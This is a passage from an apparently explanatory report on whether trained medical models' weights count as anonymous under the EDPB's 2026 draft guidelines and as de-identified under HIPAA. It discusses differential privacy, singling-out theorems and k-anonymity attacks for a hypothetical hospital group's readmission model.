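The vendor could receive the model as a file of weights or send queries to a copy that the hospital group keeps. If the vendor has the file, it can copy the model, inspect every parameter and try as many attacks as it likes, and the group can't be sure of getting the file back. With query access, the group decides who may send queries, how often, and how much detail each answer gives. It can also close the service, though the vendor keeps the answers it has already received. For these reasons, Brännvall and colleagues treat the two as separate types of release.

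Suppose the group's service returns only "high", "medium" or "low" risk and allows each clinic 200 queries a day. These limits could prevent an attack that relies on tiny differences between thousands of scores. They would not protect against someone who has the weights, which is why the EDPB separates measures that restrict outputs from protection against direct extraction.

The differential privacy guarantee is the same whether the group hands over the model file or only allows queries, because querying the weights is post-processing. Differential privacy contributes most when the group hands over the file, because the group's other controls then stop working. Limiting users to queries can justify less testing, but it doesn't automatically make the model anonymous. The EDPB wants the assessment to also consider direct access to the model, which the group's own engineers have.

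### The draft guidelines of July 2026

Opinion 28/2024 refers regulators to a 2014 opinion on anonymisation by the EDPB's predecessor. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the new guidelines follow the approach of EDPS v SRB and will replace the 2014 opinion once they are final. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. No final version had appeared by November, when Brännvall and colleagues were still using the consultation draft. The draft shows how regulators are likely to reason, but its wording may change.

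A controller can assess anonymity under the draft in two ways. In the contextual approach, it works out what each relevant person or organisation could do with the data. This follows the legal standard closely, but the controller may overlook someone's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. In the simplified approach, it ignores differences in access, resources and additional information, and asks whether identification is possible at all. If the controller makes a mistake this way, it will probably be to treat anonymous data as personal. A controller can start with the simplified approach and, if it finds a possible attack, use the contextual approach to assess whether anyone is reasonably likely to carry it out.

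Both approaches use the same three criteria, and data that meets all of them counts as anonymous.

| Criterion | What it requires | The hospital group's weights |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | The data contains no unique combination of values that relates to one person | Probably met, because the weights aren't arranged as patient records |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a person's record to other data about the same person | Probably met, for the same reason |
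| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from the data | In doubt |

Some models would fail earlier because they contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, stores its training records and compares each new patient with them, so anyone who receives the model also receives the records.

An inference is specific if it relates to one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and must rely on the data under assessment. So a fact that anyone could have worked out from general knowledge or the population at large doesn't count. That is why, in the EDPB's loan example, the bank's rating of a new applicant did not stop its old records from being anonymous.

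If the controller can't trace how an inference arises, it can compare what someone could infer from two versions of the output, one produced with the person's data and one without. This comparison resembles the definition of differential privacy, though the two may not be mathematically equivalent. The draft doesn't make this connection, and it doesn't mention differential privacy in its legal analysis, its account of No Inference or its glossary. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft doesn't say when to use differential privacy or any competing technique.

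In their paper, Brännvall and colleagues build on the consultation reply from RISE, the Swedish research institute where they work. They class differential privacy as formal evidence and attack tests as empirical evidence, which is limited by what the tests can detect. Documentation of the training is indirect evidence, because it neither measures nor limits what the model reveals. A regulator who accepted this ranking would give a good guarantee more weight than a series of failed attacks, but the draft does not require this.

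### Every patient, and for how long

Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual in it, though some may be better protected than others. If a few remain exposed, the controller must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the exposed part separately. A hospital can do this with a table by removing the exposed patients' rows. It can't remove patients from a model's weights without changing the model, so even one exposed patient could bring the entire model under the GDPR.

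This makes the unit of privacy a legal problem for the hospital group. The draft defines a "record" as all the data known to relate to one person, even if it fills several rows. The group's guarantee of epsilon 2 applies to each admission record rather than to all of a patient's data, so it doesn't directly answer the legal question.

The number of admissions per patient can determine whether an attacker's flags are reliable. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were patients in the training data. Her test is strict enough to wrongly flag only one non-patient in 10,000, or about ten people. Suppose also, as before, that the group's training behaved like a single Gaussian mechanism. If each patient had one admission, even the best possible attack would correctly flag fewer than one patient on average, so almost all her flags would be wrong. If each had five admissions, it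 could correctly flag up to 47, and about 83% of her flags would be right.

The EDPB judges an attack by whether its results are accurate and certain enough to distinguish people and treat them differently. In one of its examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of her many guesses is correct, so the attack doesn't violate No Inference. The attacker who tests patients with one admission has much the same problem, but if she tests patients with five admissions, she can act on her flags with some confidence.

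These are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve far less. But they show that the group's guarantee doesn't rule out a successful attack on its frequent patients. Attack tests may not rule one out either, because, as Brännvall and colleagues point out, they get their statistical power from many records together and provide much less evidence about any one person.

Anonymity can also be lost over time as attacks improve and more outside data becomes available. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification easier still. Paragraph 35 therefore recommends periodic reassessment where possible. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again and the controller is accountable for how it processes that data.

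A differential privacy guarantee doesn't weaken in this way, because it doesn't depend on what attackers can do. But retraining on the same records uses up more of the privacy budget, so the group should reassess the older weights each time it retrains.

### Weights given to one vendor

If the vendor will use the model for its own products, the group can take the contextual approach and start with the vendor's abilities. The vendor has the weights, competent engineers and perhaps health data from other customers. It doesn't have the other patients' records, which the worst-case attacker in the definition of differential privacy is assumed to know. The group may take that into account and could show by testing that realistic attacks on frequent patients fail.

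The vendor's promise not to identify anyone adds little. Under paragraph 34, a contractual ban isn't equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. A contractual ban can only complement technical measures, and the group should be able to verify and enforce it. A contract that requires the weights to stay on a locked server with logged access counts for more than one that only forbids attacks.

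The assessment also has to cover parties other than the vendor who might identify patients. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with excellent security still has to consider hackers, mistaken recipients and public authorities. If the vendor installs the weights in fifty clinics, the assessment has to include those clinics. Some of their patients may have been treated by the hospital group, and a doctor with a patient's chart could test whether the model seems to have been trained on that patient's data. If the clinics had means they were reasonably likely to use to identify patients, the weights would be personal data for them and, indirectly, for the vendor that supplied them. The vendor could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own server and letting clinics send queries.

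Under its present guarantee, the group can make a good case for the anonymity of patients admitted once, but not of frequent patients. Retraining the model with an epsilon of 2 per patient would give everyone the limit that now applies only to people admitted once. Together with attack tests and controlled access, this would support a credible claim that the weights are anonymous for this vendor. Otherwise, the group should treat the weights as personal data and find a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for disclosing them.

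### Weights published openly

Publishing the model removes most of the context that helped in the vendor's case, because anyone can then download the weights, including insurers, criminals, foreign intelligence agencies and patients' relatives. Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice for a release that may reach anyone. In an earlier case, OC v Commission, the CJEU took a similarly broad view of a press release and judged it from the perspective of investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average reader.

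Relatives are often the hardest people to protect against. A man may know his sister's age, her home town and the weeks she spent in hospital, but not that she was treated for alcohol dependence. He only needs to test a few possibilities against the model. If she was admitted five times, an epsilon of 2 per admission guarantees only an epsilon of 10 for all her admissions together, which is weak enough that he could learn a lot about her.

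A licence that forbids attacks would do almost nothing, since the group wouldn't know who had the file. The group also couldn't recall the copies if someone found a successful attack in 2031. The weights could then become personal data for people who had downloaded them as anonymous. A lasting mathematical limit is therefore more valuable for open publication than for a release to one vendor, but it has to cover each patient and every release from the same records.

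Even with an epsilon of 2 per patient, the model's anonymity would be open to dispute. An attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that someone was in the training data would still know too little to act on, but one who starts at 50% could reach 88%. Although much of that confidence would come from what the attacker already knew, a regulator might still consider the increase significant, and the EDPB has set no threshold. A smaller epsilon would make the claim of anonymity easier to defend, but it would also make the model less accurate.

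The group shouldn't publish the weights based on its present privacy guarantee. If the weights turned out to be personal data, the group would have publicly disclosed information about its patients' health, and it would struggle to find an Article 9 exception that allows that. A query service with limited answers would let outsiders use the model while the group kept the ability to change it or switch it off.

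## What has been proved about differential privacy and re-identification

Singling out is the only means of identifying a person that Recital 26 of the GDPR names, but the regulation doesn't define the term. Regulators therefore had to reason informally about whether a technique prevented it. Cohen and Nissim (2020) defined it mathematically in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. They proved that differential privacy prevents singling out under their definition, and that k-anonymity, an older technique that EU regulators had rated as better at preventing it, typically does not.

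### Singling out as an attack

The attacker sees something a hospital has computed from its patients' data, such as a table, a set of counts or a model's weights. She writes a description, for example "a woman born on 3 May 1961 who has had two hip operations". If it fits exactly one person in the original data, she has isolated that person, whether or not she can name them. The description, which Cohen and Nissim call a predicate, can use any condition that is true or false of a record, however complicated. It has to fit a record in the original data rather than in the output, because weights and averages contain no records.

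Isolating someone can't be enough to count as a successful attack, because anyone can do it by luck. Take 365 people chosen at random and the description "born on 15 March". If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the chance that exactly one of them has that birthday is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

More generally, a description that fits a share w of the population isolates someone among n people with probability

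B(n, w) = n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1)

This probability is highest when w is 1/n, where it is about 37% for any large n. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the population. She can use a hash function to assign each record a random-looking number from 1 to 200,000, then pick the records numbered 7. Among the hospital group's 200,000 patients, this description isolates someone about 37% of the time, even if the group publishes nothing.

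A flat baseline of 37% would be too generous, though, because a program that published one patient's complete record a fifth of the time would stay below it. Cohen and Nissim therefore make the baseline depend on how rare the description is. A description that fits one person in a billion, or roughly one person in the EU and the United States combined, would by luck isolate one of the 200,000 patients about once in 5,000 attempts. An attacker who managed it once in ten attempts must have learned something from what the group published. A mechanism is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can do significantly better than the baseline for her description.

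### Why differential privacy prevents it

The theorem holds for every differentially private mechanism whose epsilon stays bounded as the dataset grows and whose delta shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. It makes three assumptions about the setting:

- Each person has at most one record.
- The records are independent random draws from one population.
- The attacker knows everything about that population and has unlimited computing power, but knows nothing about the particular people in the data except what the output reveals.

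To see why it holds, take one patient, Maria, and suppose that the hospital had trained its model without her. The attacker's description could not then depend on Maria's record. Maria would be just another member of the population, and a description that fits a share w of the population would fit her with probability w. Training with her record can raise this probability to at most e^ε × w + δ, by the definition of differential privacy and the post-processing rule. The same is true of each of the n patients, and the attacker can't isolate anyone unless her description fits at least one of them. So

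chance of isolating someone ≤ n × (e^ε × w + δ)

For rare descriptions the baseline is close to n × w, so differential privacy limits the attacker to about e^ε times the baseline, plus n × δ. Cohen and Nissim connect this to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data much better than it matches new data. A description that singles someone out is overfitted in the same way, and researchers had already proved that differential privacy limits overfitting.

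The theorem is about growing datasets, but the inequality also applies to a dataset of fixed size. Suppose the hospital group had trained its model with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10^-7 per patient. For a description that fits one person in a billion, the limit would be about 2.1%, compared with 0.02% by chance. Delta contributes 2 percentage points of that limit (n × δ) and the epsilon term only 0.15, so a smaller delta would lower the limit much more than a smaller epsilon.

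The group's actual guarantee covers a single admission, so the assumption of one record per person fails. If every patient had five admissions and the group converted its guarantee to cover all five, n × δ alone would be 69, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability. Even if the training is treated as a single Gaussian mechanism, the limit for a one-in-a-billion description exceeds 100%. The group therefore can't rely on the theorem until it retrains with the patient as the unit of privacy.

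### The attack on k-anonymity

A table is k-anonymous if every row is identical to at least k − 1 others. Publishers achieve this by deleting details or making them coarser. Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, gives a small example with k = 2:

| Original record | Published record |
|---|---|
| ZIP 23456, age 55, female, COVID | ZIP 23456, any age, female, COVID |
| ZIP 23456, age 42, female, COVID | ZIP 23456, any age, female, COVID |
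| ZIP 12345, age 30, male, cystic fibrosis | ZIP 1234*, age 30–39, any sex, lung disease |
| ZIP 12346, age 33, female, asthma | ZIP 1234*, age 30–39, any sex, lung disease |

An attacker can take a description from the last two rows: a ZIP code beginning 1234, an age in the thirties and a lung disease. She knows that it fits exactly two of the original records. She then adds a condition that is true of about half of all people, such as an even ZIP code, and the description now fits only the woman with asthma. With pairs, adding such a condition singles out one person half the time. With groups of k people, she adds a condition that is true of one person in k, which singles out one person about 41% of the time for groups of five and about 37% for large groups.

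Those rates are no better than chance within a group. But most of the description came from the published table, and in a detailed table the number of people who fit that part can be extremely small. Cohen and Nissim analyse records made of random yes-or-no answers. If each record had 1,000 answers and a publisher kept only those on which all five members of a group agreed, about 62 would remain. A description built from 62 such answers fits fewer than one person in a billion billion, so its baseline is practically zero. The attack still succeeds about 41% of the time.

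Real medical answers are correlated and often lopsided, so real groups have less distinctive descriptions. Cohen and Nissim prove a general theorem that, if the underlying data is varied enough, the attacker's probability of success is about 37% of the probability that the software publishes a sufficiently rare group description. They expect the latter probability to be high, because designers of k-anonymity software try to preserve as much detail as they can, but they don't prove this. The attack always works against some methods, such as sorting the records and describing each group by its lowest and highest records, because those are real people's records.

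Nissim explains that k-anonymity restricts only the form of the output. The software decides which details to remove by looking at the data, so the pattern of removals can itself reveal something. Two refinements of k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness, have the same weakness. Francis and Wagner mention a test on student data from the online-course provider edX, in which Aloni Cohen re-identified 3 of 135 targets with high confidence. Under the EDPB's draft, a technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person.

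### Why exact counts can fail together

In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, earn a total of €480,000. Neither total gives anyone's salary on its own, but subtracting one from the other shows that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

Cohen and Nissim prove that a single exact count is secure against predicate singling out. A count taken over n people has only n + 1 possible values, so an attacker who hasn't seen it could guess it correctly with probability 1/(n + 1). Seeing it can therefore multiply her chance of singling someone out by at most n + 1. With a description that fits one person in a million billion, she would isolate one of the hospital group's patients by luck once in 5 billion attempts. An exact count could raise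 this to at most once in 25,000.

An attacker who can ask for many exact counts does far better. She starts with a condition that fits about one patient in 200,000, such as a particular hash value, and asks how many patients meet it. If the answer isn't 1, she tries another condition, and within ten attempts she has a 99% chance of finding one that works. Then she asks how many patients meet the condition and also smoke. The answer is 1 if her patient smokes and 0 if not. With thirty such questions, she learns thirty facts about one person. If each fact is independent and true of half the population, her final description fits about one person in 200 trillion. A description that rare would isolate a patient by luck once in a billion attempts.

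Refusing to publish small counts, a common precaution in statistical offices, doesn't stop her. She can ask how many patients were born in an even-numbered month, then how many were born in an even-numbered month or meet her condition. If the answers are 100,012 and 100,013, exactly one patient born in an odd-numbered month meets the condition. She can disguise the question about smoking in the same way, and every count she sees will be close to 100,000.

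Differentially private counts resist this because the noise hides a difference of 1 and must grow with the number of questions to stay within the privacy budget. If 31 counts share an epsilon of 2, the Laplace noise on each has a scale of 15.5. Noise without a budget may not be enough. Nissim recounts a theorem, which he and Irit Dinur published in 2003, that an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct at least 95% of a column of yes-or-no data if the errors stay within a certain multiple of the square root of the number of people.

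So security against predicate singling out lacks the composition property that differential privacy has. Cohen and Nissim also construct a pair of releases that are each secure alone but not together. One is a secret key derived from half of the dataset, and the other is the last person's record encrypted with that key, so anyone who has both can read the record. They admit that this example is contrived, but the attack with counts uses very ordinary statistics. A regulator who checked each publication separately for singling out could approve every step of that attack.

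Regulators can misjudge how well a real system anonymizes data. Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, mention a commercial tool that the French data protection authority had certified as delivering "GDPR-level anonymity". Cohen and Nissim later showed that attackers could reconstruct data from the tool's answers.

The largest known case is the 2010 US census. Nissim reports that the published tables could be used to reconstruct the sex, race, ethnicity, neighbourhood block and approximate age of 71% of the population. Matching the results with commercial databases correctly re-identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The Census Bureau had earlier estimated the risk at 0.003%.

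Critics objected that these figures lacked a proper baseline. According to Francis and Wagner, other researchers reached a similar reconstruction rate by assigning characteristics at random from national statistics, and Francis predicted race and ethnicity better by guessing the majority group in each block. In 2023 the bureau's researchers published a revised analysis that focused on people outside their block's majority. They could infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, which is far below the original figure but still about 900,000 people.

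### The 2014 verdicts

The EDPB's predecessor had assessed both techniques six years before Cohen and Nissim's paper. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) includes a table of whether three risks remain after each technique:

| Technique | Singling out | Linkability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |

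The Working Party reasoned that k people who share the same published values can't be told apart. This is true of the rows in the published table but not of the people in the original data, as the attack on the asthma patient shows. Its cautious "may not" for differential privacy is easier to defend. The Working Party also warned that publishers often add too little noise and that an attacker can combine the answers to several queries. Both warnings are correct, but it presented the second as a failure of differential privacy, when the privacy budget exists to control that risk.

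The Working Party also considered differentially private results to be personal data as long as the controller kept the original records. The hospital group could not have avoided this by deleting the records, because it needs them for treatment. The EDPB has moved away from this view, and its 2026 draft uses "anonymisation" for any processing that produces anonymous data, whether or not the controller deletes the originals.

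Cohen and Nissim reject one possible defence of the 2014 table, that k-anonymity prevents singling out by definition because regulators decide what the term means. They answer that the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis for its verdicts, and that defining privacy as whatever a favoured technique delivers has repeatedly gone wrong. A better objection to their k-anonymity proof is that the attacker usually can't tell whether she has succeeded. The EDPB now asks whether an attack gives results certain enough to treat someone differently, and a description that fits exactly one person 37% of the time might not qualify. This objection doesn't apply to methods that publish the lowest and highest record in each group, because the attacker knows that those records are real.

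The 2026 draft does not entirely close the gap. Its No Record Isolation criterion tests for unique combinations of values in the published data, so a table in which every row has k − 1 copies always passes. Only the No Linkage or No Inference criterion could reveal a weakness in such a table.

### A necessary condition for anonymity

Cohen and Nissim claim that a technique must prevent predicate singling out to anonymise personal data in general, but not that preventing it is enough. They deliberately assume a weak attacker, who has no outside knowledge of anyone in the data, and a convenient special case in which records are random and independent. A technique that fails under these conditions can't be safe against better-informed attackers and messier data. Altman and colleagues make the legal side of the argument, and also maintain that any theory of singling out based on the regulators'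 guidance needs a baseline, because no anonymisation technique can stop people from guessing.

If a technique prevents singling out under the same conditions, that proves less than a failure would, because real attackers may know the target's relatives or the dates of a hospital stay. Real patients' records are also not independent, since families share genes and infections spread through households. Even a technique that prevents singling out might allow linkage or inference, which are separate risks.

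These are gaps in the definition of predicate singling out, and differential privacy fills some of them. Its guarantee covers repeated releases and holds against an attacker who knows every other record. It is also stricter than the definition, because a single exact count passes Cohen and Nissim's test without being differentially private. The theorem links differential privacy to the legal term "singling out". Nissim calls such results "legal theorems". The mathematics in them is certain, but a court could still decide that the term means something else. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, also points out that even Cohen and Nissim's definition applies to the mechanism, whereas the test in Recital 26 applies to the data.

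### The EDPB's comparison of A(D) and A(D′)

Paragraph 71b and footnotes 43 and 44 of the EDPB's draft come closer to the definition of differential privacy than anything the Working Party wrote. Footnote 43 compares the result of anonymising a dataset with the result of anonymising the same dataset without John Smith's data. If an inference about John, such as whether he has diabetes, works in the same way from both results, it can't have come from his data. Under footnote 44, an inference counts against anonymity only if it leads to a "significantly different" belief on which somebody could act.

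Differential privacy and this test both permit inferences about the population. Francis and Wagner give the example of an attack that predicts people's sex from their profession with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers, of whom 98% are men, the attacker has learned nothing from any individual's record.

Choosing the wrong comparison can make a harmless model look dangerous. Francis and Wagner discuss a 2014 study of a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The study concluded that the model exposed patients' data, because an attack was 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value was. But the attack was only 3% more precise for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. The EDPB's comparison avoids this error because A(D′) contains everything that the other patients reveal about John.

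Both approaches also catch leaks in summaries that look safe. In another of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that everyone in the team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5. The manager therefore knows that John, a team member, rated it 3 or lower. If the company had left his answer out, the manager could only have suspected this.

When delta is zero, epsilon limits how far the two beliefs can diverge. Suppose someone interprets the same weights twice, first as the result of training with John's data and then as the result of training without it. Whether or not John has diabetes, the probability of those weights differs by at most a factor of e^ε between the two cases. Their odds that he has diabetes can therefore differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε). If they would put the chance that he has it at 30% when interpreting the weights as A(D′), they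 could put it at no more than 34% when interpreting them as A(D) with an epsilon of 0.1 per patient, and no more than 96% with an epsilon of 2.

The EDPB gives no figure for a significant difference, and its wording suggests that significance depends on the decision at stake. With the same epsilon, a change from 30% to 34% could matter to an insurer that rejects everyone above 32% but would hardly matter to a company choosing which advertisements to show.

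The draft's test also concerns inferences that someone could actually make from a particular release, while differential privacy must hold for every possible dataset and output. An exact readmission rate for 200,000 patients isn't differentially private at any epsilon, but someone would need near-complete knowledge of the other patients to learn about John from it, so it could pass the EDPB's test. Differential privacy is stricter in this respect, and a controller may reasonably choose a release that satisfies only the legal test.

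Training is random, so two runs on identical records usually produce different weights, and a difference between one A(D) and one A(D′) may have nothing to do with John. To apply paragraph 71b to a model, the controller therefore has to compare many runs on D with many runs on D′. Brännvall and colleagues see differential privacy and attack tests as two ways to make this comparison. In their account, the guarantee puts an upper limit on what the model reveals, and a successful attack puts a lower limit on it.

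### A limit on change and a limit on risk

Elsewhere in the draft, the EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in reality for every person in the data. That requirement limits how high the risk may be. Epsilon limits only how much the risk can change, so even an epsilon of zero cannot lower a likelihood that was already high.

To turn epsilon into a limit on how sure an observer can become, a controller has to assume how sure the observer was at the start. If the hospital group wanted nobody to become more than 10% sure that a given person was in the training data, an epsilon of 2 per patient with a negligible delta would let it promise this only for observers who start below 1.5%. An analyst at the vendor who knows that the hospitals serve ten million people starts at 2% and could reach 13%. A neighbour who saw the ambulance starts much higher. The group can estimate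 these starting beliefs from what it knows about the recipients, but the privacy proof does not provide them.

A large relative change in belief can also leave the risk insignificant. At an epsilon of 2, a belief of one in a million can rise to about seven in a million, which is still too low for anyone to act on.

The No Inference criterion partly reconciles the two standards, because it disregards what people could have learned from general knowledge or from the population. At an epsilon of 0.1, a neighbour who was already 90% sure can become at most 91% sure, and a regulator could sensibly attribute almost none of that certainty to the model. But the EDPB doesn't say that its general requirement works the same way, or explain how to treat an observer whose certainty comes substantially from both prior knowledge and the model.

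Brännvall and colleagues list as an open question under what conditions a formal guarantee can show that a release meets No Inference under the simplified approach, in which the controller ignores differences between recipients. Their example is a statistics office that publishes differentially private counts and averages from a sensitive register. The guarantee seems to suit this approach because it holds for any recipient, but they know of no data protection authority that has set values for its parameters. They add that the right values may depend on the context of the release even under the simplified approach, which is meant to spare controllers much of that analysis.

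Footnote 43 of the draft describes removing everything about John Smith from the data, so epsilon has to cover all of a patient's admissions. Paragraph 77 warns that people can combine several statistics from the same source, so epsilon also has to cover every release from the same records.

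## When a trained model is de-identified under HIPAA

If the weights are de-identified under HIPAA, the hospital group's US sites can give them to the vendor without restriction. Section 164.514(a) of the Privacy Rule requires that the information not identify anyone and that there be no reasonable basis to believe somebody could use it to do so. Under section 164.514(b), a hospital may conclude that information meets this standard "only if" it uses either Safe Harbor, which is a checklist of identifiers to remove, or Expert Determination, which is an assessment of risk in which epsilon can be part of the evidence.

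### Safe Harbor

The hospital has to remove 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names, phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
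- geographic units smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- all parts of dates related to the patient except the year, and ages over 89, which the hospital may group as "90 or older"
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. HHS's 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, which lacks the force of law but shows how the department reads the Rule, defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has this knowledge if the recipient has said that it owns a table for identifying the patients. Having read studies about re-identification isn't enough, because HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be a simple method.

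*An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025) found that health datasets meeting HIPAA's requirements were still vulnerable to privacy attacks. HHS accepts that data properly de-identified under either of HIPAA's de-identification methods still carries some risk.

### Expert Determination

This route requires someone with appropriate knowledge of accepted statistical and scientific methods to find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small". The expert must consider the information alone and in combination with other reasonably available information, and document the methods and results.

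HHS sets no numerical level for a "very small" risk, because the same dataset can be safe in one environment and risky in another. It also leaves the choice of k to the expert when a hospital uses k-anonymity. The guidance includes two percentages as examples of distinguishability, not as limits on risk. The combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, which is its example of low distinguishability. The combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half, which is its example of high distinguishability.

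HHS adds that whether data meets the standard doesn't depend on how useful it is. The hospital group therefore can't defend a large epsilon by showing that a smaller one would make the model useless.

No degree or certificate makes someone an expert under HIPAA. In an investigation, HHS would look at the person's training and professional experience, including experience with de-identifying health information. For a model trained with DP-SGD, the group may need both a statistician and an engineer, because a statistician experienced in de-identifying hospital tables may never have checked a privacy accountant, and an engineer who has built one may know little about where patients' names and diagnoses appear together.

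The Rule doesn't require an expert's determination to have an expiry date either. Some experts set one anyway, based on how quickly they expect computing power and outside data to change. HHS says that data a hospital has already shared doesn't automatically lose its protection when the period ends, but an expert should re-examine later releases to the same recipient. The EDPB's draft is stricter, because it treats data as personal again once identification becomes likely enough. For the hospital group, each yearly retraining is a sensible time for a new determination.

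### What HHS has said about AI models

In the preamble to its proposed rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS says that the HIPAA Rules protect electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation maintains for its covered functions. HHS notes that generative AI tools have produced names and personal information from their training data, and warns that training on patient data could lead to impermissible disclosures. An organisation's risk analysis should therefore consider how much PHI an AI tool accesses, who receives the data and who receives the output.

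The passage protects PHI *in* a prediction model, but it does not make every model trained on patient records PHI. It leaves open how to tell whether a particular model contains any PHI, and it does not mention differential privacy.

It also carries limited legal weight because the rule it introduces is still a proposal. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, HHS asked for comments on AI but did not propose stronger protections for the data AI tools use. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, suspects HHS will finalise only some of the amendments, probably the less controversial ones. For now, a hospital has to apply the two de-identification routes to a model's weights without official instructions for doing so.

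### A model that repeats a patient's story

Suppose the group deletes every listed identifier from its discharge notes and fine-tunes a language model on the edited notes without differential privacy. When a user asks about hand injuries, the model reproduces a paragraph about a beekeeper in her forties who lost two fingers in a honey extractor and whose brother is a surgeon on the same ward. Do the model's weights satisfy Safe Harbor because they have no field for a name, a date or a ZIP code?

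A model trained on patient notes is not de-identified if the hospital missed one of HIPAA's listed identifiers when deleting them from the notes. HHS requires the hospital to remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, including in free text, if it is recognisable as an identifier. If a name was left in one note and the model outputs it, the hospital has failed to remove an identifier.

Even with names removed, the last item on the list may still cover the beekeeper, because her job and accident together could be a unique identifying characteristic. HHS gives the occupation "current President of State University" as an example of one. The hospital might also have actual knowledge if it knew that the local newspaper had reported the accident. But many distinctive stories meet neither condition. A model could then reproduce the paragraph word for word and still satisfy Safe Harbor, since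 nothing on the list prohibits memorisation. A strong differential privacy guarantee for each patient would make this very unlikely, but Safe Harbor doesn't require one.

The actual-knowledge condition also gives hospitals a reason not to test their models for identifying information. A hospital that has never attacked its own model may honestly say it has no such knowledge, but it can no longer say so once it runs an attack and extracts an identifying paragraph. HHS's 2025 statement encourages testing by calling for risk analysis of AI tools. But that duty concerns PHI, and a hospital that already considers its model's weights de-identified would argue that the duty doesn't cover them.

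### A private table with dates and ZIP codes

The opposite mismatch arises if the group uses differential privacy to produce a synthetic table, with an epsilon of 0.1 per patient. Each row describes an invented patient with a full admission date and a five-digit ZIP code. The table reveals almost nothing about any real patient, yet hospitals must remove both details to meet the Safe Harbor standard.

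The group could argue that there is nothing to remove, because the Rule covers identifiers "of the individual" and dates "directly related to an individual", and an invented patient is not an individual. This is a reasonable reading, but HHS applies the list strictly. Even parts of identifiers, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of their social security numbers, make a dataset fail. HHS also discusses replacing true values with random nearby ones, such as an age up to two years off, only as a method for Expert Determination. HHS could treat a synthetic ZIP code the same way, as an altered version of a real one.

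The group's reading also depends on how the table was made, which nobody can check from the columns. A poorly designed generator can copy real rows, including real patients' dates, and Safe Harbor doesn't require anyone to examine the generator. The group should assume that the table fails Safe Harbor and either use Expert Determination or change the columns. A table with the year, a three-digit ZIP code where the Rule permits it, and the number of days between admissions would avoid the dispute and still give a readmission study the intervals it needs.

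A trained model can have a similar problem. If the readmission model uses ZIP codes as categories, its file includes a list of them with at least one parameter for each. If engineers compiled the list from the patients' records, an entry for a ZIP code with a single patient reveals that the hospitals treated someone from there. The noise in the weights doesn't hide the list. The engineers should take the list from a public source or leave ZIP codes out.

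Expert Determination is also safer than arguing that a model's weights are an aggregate and so need neither route. HHS doesn't consider a health plan's average member age to be PHI, and the group could say the same of its weights. That argument is fairly persuasive for a model with 50 coefficients fitted to 200,000 patients, and much less so for a language model with a billion parameters. For both models, though, it relies on the same judgement, that there is no reasonable basis for identifying anyone, and section 164.514(b) lets a hospital make that judgement only through Safe Harbor or an expert.

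### How an expert could use epsilon

The expert would first consider who will receive the model. HHS suggests asking how stable a fact about a patient is, how well it distinguishes her, and where someone could find it next to her name. A birth date is risky on all three counts. A blood glucose reading changes from day to day and rarely appears with a name outside health care. To test whether a patient was in the training data, the vendor would need most of the fields the model uses, including diagnoses and earlier admissions. A vendor that only writes software won't have them, but one that also hosts other hospitals' records may.

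An attacker might not need the record used in training. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random halves of several patient datasets. They found that including a patient's old records could change the models' predictions on that patient's later records. In one collection of electrocardiograms, they detected this in recordings made more than 25 years after the last one used for training. An expert who sets a time limit therefore shouldn't assume that patients' charts will soon differ too much from the training data to be useful to an attacker. However, the researchers detected the effect by comparing about 100 models trained with each patient's records and 100 trained without them, whereas the vendor would have one model.

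The expert also has to decide which later recipients of the model to consider. If the vendor plans to install the weights in fifty clinics, the clinics are anticipated recipients on any sensible reading.

The Rule protects "an individual who is a subject of the information", so epsilon has to cover everything the training data holds about one patient. The group's current guarantee covers each admission separately, which is too weak. Suppose the group retrains with the patient as the unit of privacy, an epsilon of 1, and a delta small enough to ignore.

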